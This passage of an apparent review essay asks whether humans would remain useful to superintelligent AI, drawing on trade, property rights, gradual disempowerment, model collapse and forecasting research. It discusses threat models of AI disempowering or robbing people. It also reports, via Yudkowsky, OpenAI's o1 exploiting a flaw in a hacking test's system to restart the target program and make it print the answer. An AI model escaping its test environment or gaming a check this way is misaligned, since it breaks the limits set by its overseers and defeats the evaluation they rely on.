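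In these figures, ants produce more than they consume because feeding them costs little. A person sweeping the same floor by hand would have to charge more to live. Grace's example supports her claim that a much weaker creature can be worth paying, but it is less reassuring about humans, whose upkeep is high. She agrees that humans may at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. People might still do niche work for a while, or be paid just to move out of the way.

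Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a less hopeful comparison, with horses, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He first shows that Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage works. One country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive country needs 50. If they trade, they need only 25 and 45. But the calculation assumes that workers in both countries survive whatever they earn. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay.

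Yudkowsky also argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If AI systems could capture all the Sun's light, sparing Earth's share would be like the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford that, but this doesn't mean he would pay it for something he does not want. People could not buy the sunlight with their labor either, unless they could use that light to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could.

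Hunger explains some of the harshest treatment of old foragers, but nothing is scarce in Yudkowsky's example. He calculates that 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would power every living human body. Whether people survive therefore depends much more on the AI's goals than on its resources. Yudkowsky says his essay refutes only the argument from the size of the solar system, and that whether developers can make AI care about people is a separate question.

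His argument also requires that some AI would want almost unlimited energy. As evidence of persistence, he describes OpenAI's o1 model taking a hacking test in which the target program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This shows that the model did not give up easily on its task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want that much energy. His better argument is that if one company builds an AI that is content with little, that company or a rival can earn more by building one that does more.

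### Trade protected by law

Salib and Goldstein hope that trade can prevent conflict between people and AI as well as feed people. They argue that current law gives people and misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people want, reason to attack each other. People could delete such an AI at any time, so it would do best to disable them first, and they would do best to delete it before it could. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack, and a side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other does not fight back.

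One proposal would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides could gain from trade. If each side gains 3 units from every trade, then after 1,667 trades it has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. A court can enforce a contract to exchange one vaccine for some computing time, unlike a promise never to start a war.

This result depends on how much both sides value the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking yields more. The model also counts the gain from an attack only once, although an AI that took people's land could keep using it. In the energy example, a person produces one B from the 2 units that support them for an hour,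 while an AI could produce four from the same 2 units.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in existing resources would protect people only until those resources had been traded away. After that, protection would depend on human labor remaining valuable to AI. They cite a study of Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. But each group presumably had something the other could not easily provide for itself, and people alongside far more capable AI might have nothing like that to offer.

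### Living as retirees

People who cannot earn their upkeep may still be able to live on what they own. In the energy example, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns 1,000 units and needs 4,000. If they owned property worth 60,000 units that returned 5 percent a year, the income would cover the missing 3,000. They would not have to be useful to receive it, provided that others respected their ownership.

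The economist Robin Hanson compares humans to retirees in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems", digital copies of human minds. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), he calls it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans will "become the retirees of this new world". Ems might be reluctant to rob or kill people if both relied on the same legal and financial systems, and if many ems kept social ties to people. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposes strong enforcement of retirement and inheritance contracts. Later generations would hesitate to break these contracts because the damage could spread to the other contracts their own society relies on.

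Guive Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. If AI systems own property, each has reason to fear being robbed next once robbing others becomes normal. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he adds that killing humans or stealing from them would undermine a property system that AI systems would find extremely valuable. Their reasoning would resemble that of a young forager who feeds the old partly because he will be old himself. Newer systems may make an AI system obsolete, even though it does not age.

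The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that people in Hanson's world would be rich and own most of the economy, but he doubts that this would last. Ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates in the Econlib exchange that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year is about 40 percent. At that rate, it would pass 60 percent after two years and 90 percent after five.

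Hanson replies that he offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he can say little about what follows the year or two his book covers. Caplan's figure also assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation. It might fall as respect for property became firmly established, as Hanson expects, or rise as people mattered less to the economy. But Caplan's general point holds for any AI that changes much faster than people do. Retirees today need their property to stay safe for a few decades, during which laws usually change slowly.

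AI systems could also take people's wealth without abolishing property. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* points out that hyperinflation could wipe out old savings. Another commenter imagines 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. They would pay for oxygen for everyone already alive, but not for anyone born later. Taxes could have a similar effect. If land were taxed on what its most productive user could earn, a family living where a data center could stand would owe more than it could pay.

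Owners can also single out one group and keep protecting everyone else. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they could not recover loans to anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned. This supports Assadi's claim that theft from one group harms trade more widely. But the Inquisition seized the accused merchants' property anyway, and it would be easier to tell humans from AI than sincere Christians from insincere ones.

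The retiree argument also applies only to people who own enough. Among the Samburu, ownership protected senior men much better than widows. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of compute. He suggests redistributing it through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Either would give people without savings something like a pension, but they would depend on a government to keep paying it.

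### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments and markets would keep protecting people who were no longer useful. They argue that these institutions serve human interests largely because they depend on human work. Labor receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. States need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and obey most laws without being forced to. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

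In a milder outcome, people would stay well off, perhaps through investments or a universal income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a more severe one, AI would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or markets would stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. This could happen without anyone breaking the law. For example, if a data center offers a landowner more than three times as much as a farmer does, the landowner may choose the data center, and food would become more expensive.

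Competition makes this process hard to stop. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets faster AI systems decide, even if the managers of both would prefer to keep people in charge. The same pressure could affect countries.

Modern states support many people who cannot work, including the very old and the severely disabled, which is some evidence that institutions can protect people who do not earn their upkeep. But those people can often vote, and they have relatives who work and pay taxes. No state has yet had to decide how to treat its citizens when it did not need any of them, so Kulveit and colleagues' claim has not been directly tested.

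*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled before AI could do all essential work, people would keep some bargaining power. Wages recover for a similar reason in Korinek and Suh's scenario with a long tail of difficult tasks. Laws to protect people's property, or to give everyone a share of the income from AI, would also be easier to pass while companies and governments still needed human workers.

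## Whether human knowledge would stay valuable to such AI

People whose work could not cover their upkeep might still be worth supporting for what they know. Among foragers, four conditions make an elder's knowledge hard to replace. It exists only in her head, because nobody has written it down. It covers events that younger people have not seen, such as a drought forty years ago. It takes years to learn. Her pupils eventually forget or die, so the next generation needs a teacher too.

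None of these conditions would last long once there is an AI system that keeps what it learns and shares it with every copy. Once an old woman has told one system which spring still runs in a dry year, or how people survived the last drought, every copy can use that information. Once one system has learned a skill, its owner can copy it as quickly as transferring a file, however long a person would need to learn it.

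Repeated teaching matters most in the long run. Suppose each generation of a camp has 20 learners, and each needs 100 hours of an elder's time to learn a skill. Over ten generations, elders spend 20,000 hours teaching it. AI systems would need at most 100 hours in total, so human teachers would have steady work only if there were always something new to teach.

Current AI systems do forget. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on new tasks makes it worse at earlier ones. But developers can keep the earlier version or mix old examples into the new training.

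### Training AI on text written by AI

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, so people might stay valuable as a source of more of it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) makes a well-known argument for this. It describes "model collapse", a loss of quality that builds up when each model learns from text produced by the one before.

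When each AI model learns from text written by the one before it, rare facts disappear first, much as a camp can lose the memory of a drought. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next one. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the thousandth power) that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, no later model in the chain can learn about it.

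Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real articles less well and produced errors that the first model would never have made. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse. They concluded that data about real human interactions with AI would become increasingly valuable.

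Later work made collapse look easier to avoid. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many of the alarming results came from assuming that developers delete all earlier data after training each model. If developers instead add AI text to the human text they already have, the average error does not grow without limit, even if human text becomes a tiny share of the total.

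Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take in the simplest mathematical model, where the number of generations before collapse is proportional to the amount of data. With as much data as there is public text, developers could train trillions of generations of AI models before noticing a problem. The researchers still expected models to lose some rare cases, but could not say how many or how fast.

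Researchers disagree about how serious the danger of collapse is. Xie and Hu call collapse inevitable when models train only on AI text, and report that it typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh human data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves collapse in a simple case where AI text completely replaces human text, but adds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the result. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simple model in which successive learners trained on generated data can settle into a stable pattern instead of getting worse.

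Even the more worried view gives AI a stronger reason to keep human records than to keep people. In the formula Xie and Hu use, each round of training mixes AI output with the original human data, which a developer can store. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have already collected large amounts of such data. If the main purpose of stored text is to prevent collapse, it will work just as well after the people who wrote it have died, though it cannot cover later events.

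### Learning with fewer human examples

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures of human-written web pages, AI rewrites of such pages, and AI-written textbooks. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on web text, and training on AI textbooks alone was notably worse.

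The proportions understate the importance of human writing in this study, since the rewritten pages took their content from human ones. But Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted English text from existing collections, a test that favors training on human writing. An AI system judged by whether its proofs were correct or its circuits worked might need much less human writing.

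Developers also pay experts to write problems and grade answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way to train a model without them. A single model generates tasks, solves them and learns from both, but it needs an environment that can check its answers, for example by running code. The method can therefore more easily replace a mathematician who grades proofs than a reader who judges whether a eulogy is moving.

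Most such systems start from a model already trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead used two small models that began with random settings. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The first model earned a reward when its programs helped the second build on what it had recently learned, so programs that were too easy or purely random earned little reward. The first model soon wrote a program that produces the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers found no program that did this among 164 million generated at random.

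The second model became steadily better at predicting human text, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any of them. The models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers used some web text and DNA data to choose the training settings. Even so, the result suggests that AI can learn part of what it would learn from human text without training on any.

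To explain which part, Cowsik and colleagues write a model's prediction error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*c^*β* + *C*/*D*u^*γ*

*N* is the size of the model. *D*u is the amount of general structure the model has learned, such as repetition and nesting, and *D*c is the amount it has learned about the particular world that produced the data. *E* is error that no training can remove, and the other letters are constants. Suppose the four terms are 1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, for a total error of 2.6. Unlimited practice on programs the model wrote itself would remove the last term and lower the error to 2.0, but leave the 0.8 that comes from missing facts.

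An AI system cannot work out from practice alone which spring ran dry last year. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that such facts must come from interaction with the world. People are one source, but an AI system could also get them from cameras, instruments and robots.

### The origin of the cryptographic seeds

People who took part in an event may know facts about it that nobody else can discover, but they can also mislead others, as the search for the origin of certain numbers in cryptography shows. These numbers, called "seeds", are starting values used to calculate the mathematical curves behind many digital signatures, including those that protect much of the web. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied them without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a hidden weakness.

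Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), an article from the developer of the Claude AI models, recounts the best explanation people had for the seeds. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, recalled that a program had produced them by scrambling a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", into numbers. Neither he nor the colleague who wrote the program remembered the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the phrases.

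*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase theory. In under half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a phrase.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the program and getting the same seeds. The seed for one of the most widely used curves came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The old story gave the right year but the wrong method, so people searched for phrases that did not exist.

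This puzzle suited an AI system because anyone could check a guess against the published seeds, and two years contain only about 63 million seconds to try. If the NSA had picked the seeds by rolling dice, only a witness could have revealed that. The program also produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no good explanation for why the agency left out the rest, but someone who was there might still know.

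### Forecasting and human judgment

Long experience might also help people judge situations that nobody has seen before. Forecasting contests test this, because people and AI systems make their predictions before the answer exists. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with teams of AI bots.

| Season | Professionals' lead over the bot team, points per question |
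|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer 2026 result was a statistical tie between the ten professionals and the ten best bots. If the two groups had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least this large about 93 percent of the time. But four of the professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

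In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from another contest. Several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The human predictions dated from 2024, and the organizers planned to collect new ones in the fall of 2026. Comparing AI with humans requires human predictions, but an AI system can improve its forecasts by checking them against what actually happens.

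People could be worth consulting even if they forecast less well than AI, as long as they make different mistakes. If a person and an AI are both typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error to about 7. If the AI's typical error falls to 4, the best weighted average of the two is off by 3.7. If it falls to 1, adding the person's forecast only reduces it to 0.995. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since people and AIs read much of the same news and are likely to share some mistakes.

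### Local and unrecorded knowledge

The knowledge most likely to stay useful is local and unrecorded. A farmer may know which corner of a field floods in March, and a retired plumber may know where the old pipes run under a street. AI systems cannot deduce these facts, and asking the plumber may be much cheaper than digging up the street.

But an AI system would give no more energy for a fact than it would use to find it out another way. In the earlier energy example, a person needed 4,000 units a year to live. If surveying the field takes 50 units, the farmer can get at most 50 for what he knows, and only once. He would need to trade 80 such facts every year to live on them, and a neighbor who knew the same things would reduce how much he could get for each.

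Memories of events that left no other trace are harder to replace, since no survey can recover what people said at an unrecorded meeting. These memories give an AI system a reason to interview old people while they can still remember. Once it has recorded their answers, it has much less reason to keep the people alive.

### People's authority over their own wishes

People also know what they want, and they have to keep telling others because their wishes change. A sick woman might prefer six months at home to a year in a hospital. AI might eventually predict her choice better than she could, so she may not remain the best source of information about it. But the choice would still be hers. If the AI predicted she would go home and she chose the hospital, a doctor who respects her wishes would take her to the hospital.

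This authority does not depend on skill, so better AI cannot make it obsolete. However, it matters only to an AI that already cares what people want or has to obey them. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers would want to know people's wishes only while those people could help or obstruct it. Telling it that the woman wants to go home would give it no reason to take her there.

Parents ask a child what she wants for dinner because they already intend to feed her. Her answer affects what they cook, but they would feed her even if she did not answer. Human wishes could likewise guide an AI that cared about people, but could not make an indifferent one start caring.

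Much of the demand for human feedback depends on the same kind of concern. A company pays people to rate an AI system's answers because it wants to sell the system to people. Shumailov and colleagues expected data on human interactions to become more valuable, but such data would be worth much less to an AI that had no reason to serve or deal with humans.

### Humans as objects of study

An AI that did not care what people want might still want to study people, perhaps to learn how evolution produces intelligence. It would not need many of them for this. To estimate what share of humanity holds some belief, it could ask 1,000 randomly chosen people and usually be within 3 percentage points of the truth. With a million, it would usually be within 0.1 points, so for most purposes asking the other eight billion would add very little.

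Studying rare traits would require more people. A trait found in one person in ten million would probably not appear in a group of one million, but about 800 people alive today would have it. An AI that wanted to study such traits might keep more people, or only their DNA and medical records.

Being worth studying would not guarantee good treatment either. A researcher studying how free people govern a city has to leave some people free, but a researcher studying how people behave in a famine might cause one. Medical researchers depend on laboratory mice and may feed and house them carefully for months, then kill them to examine their organs.
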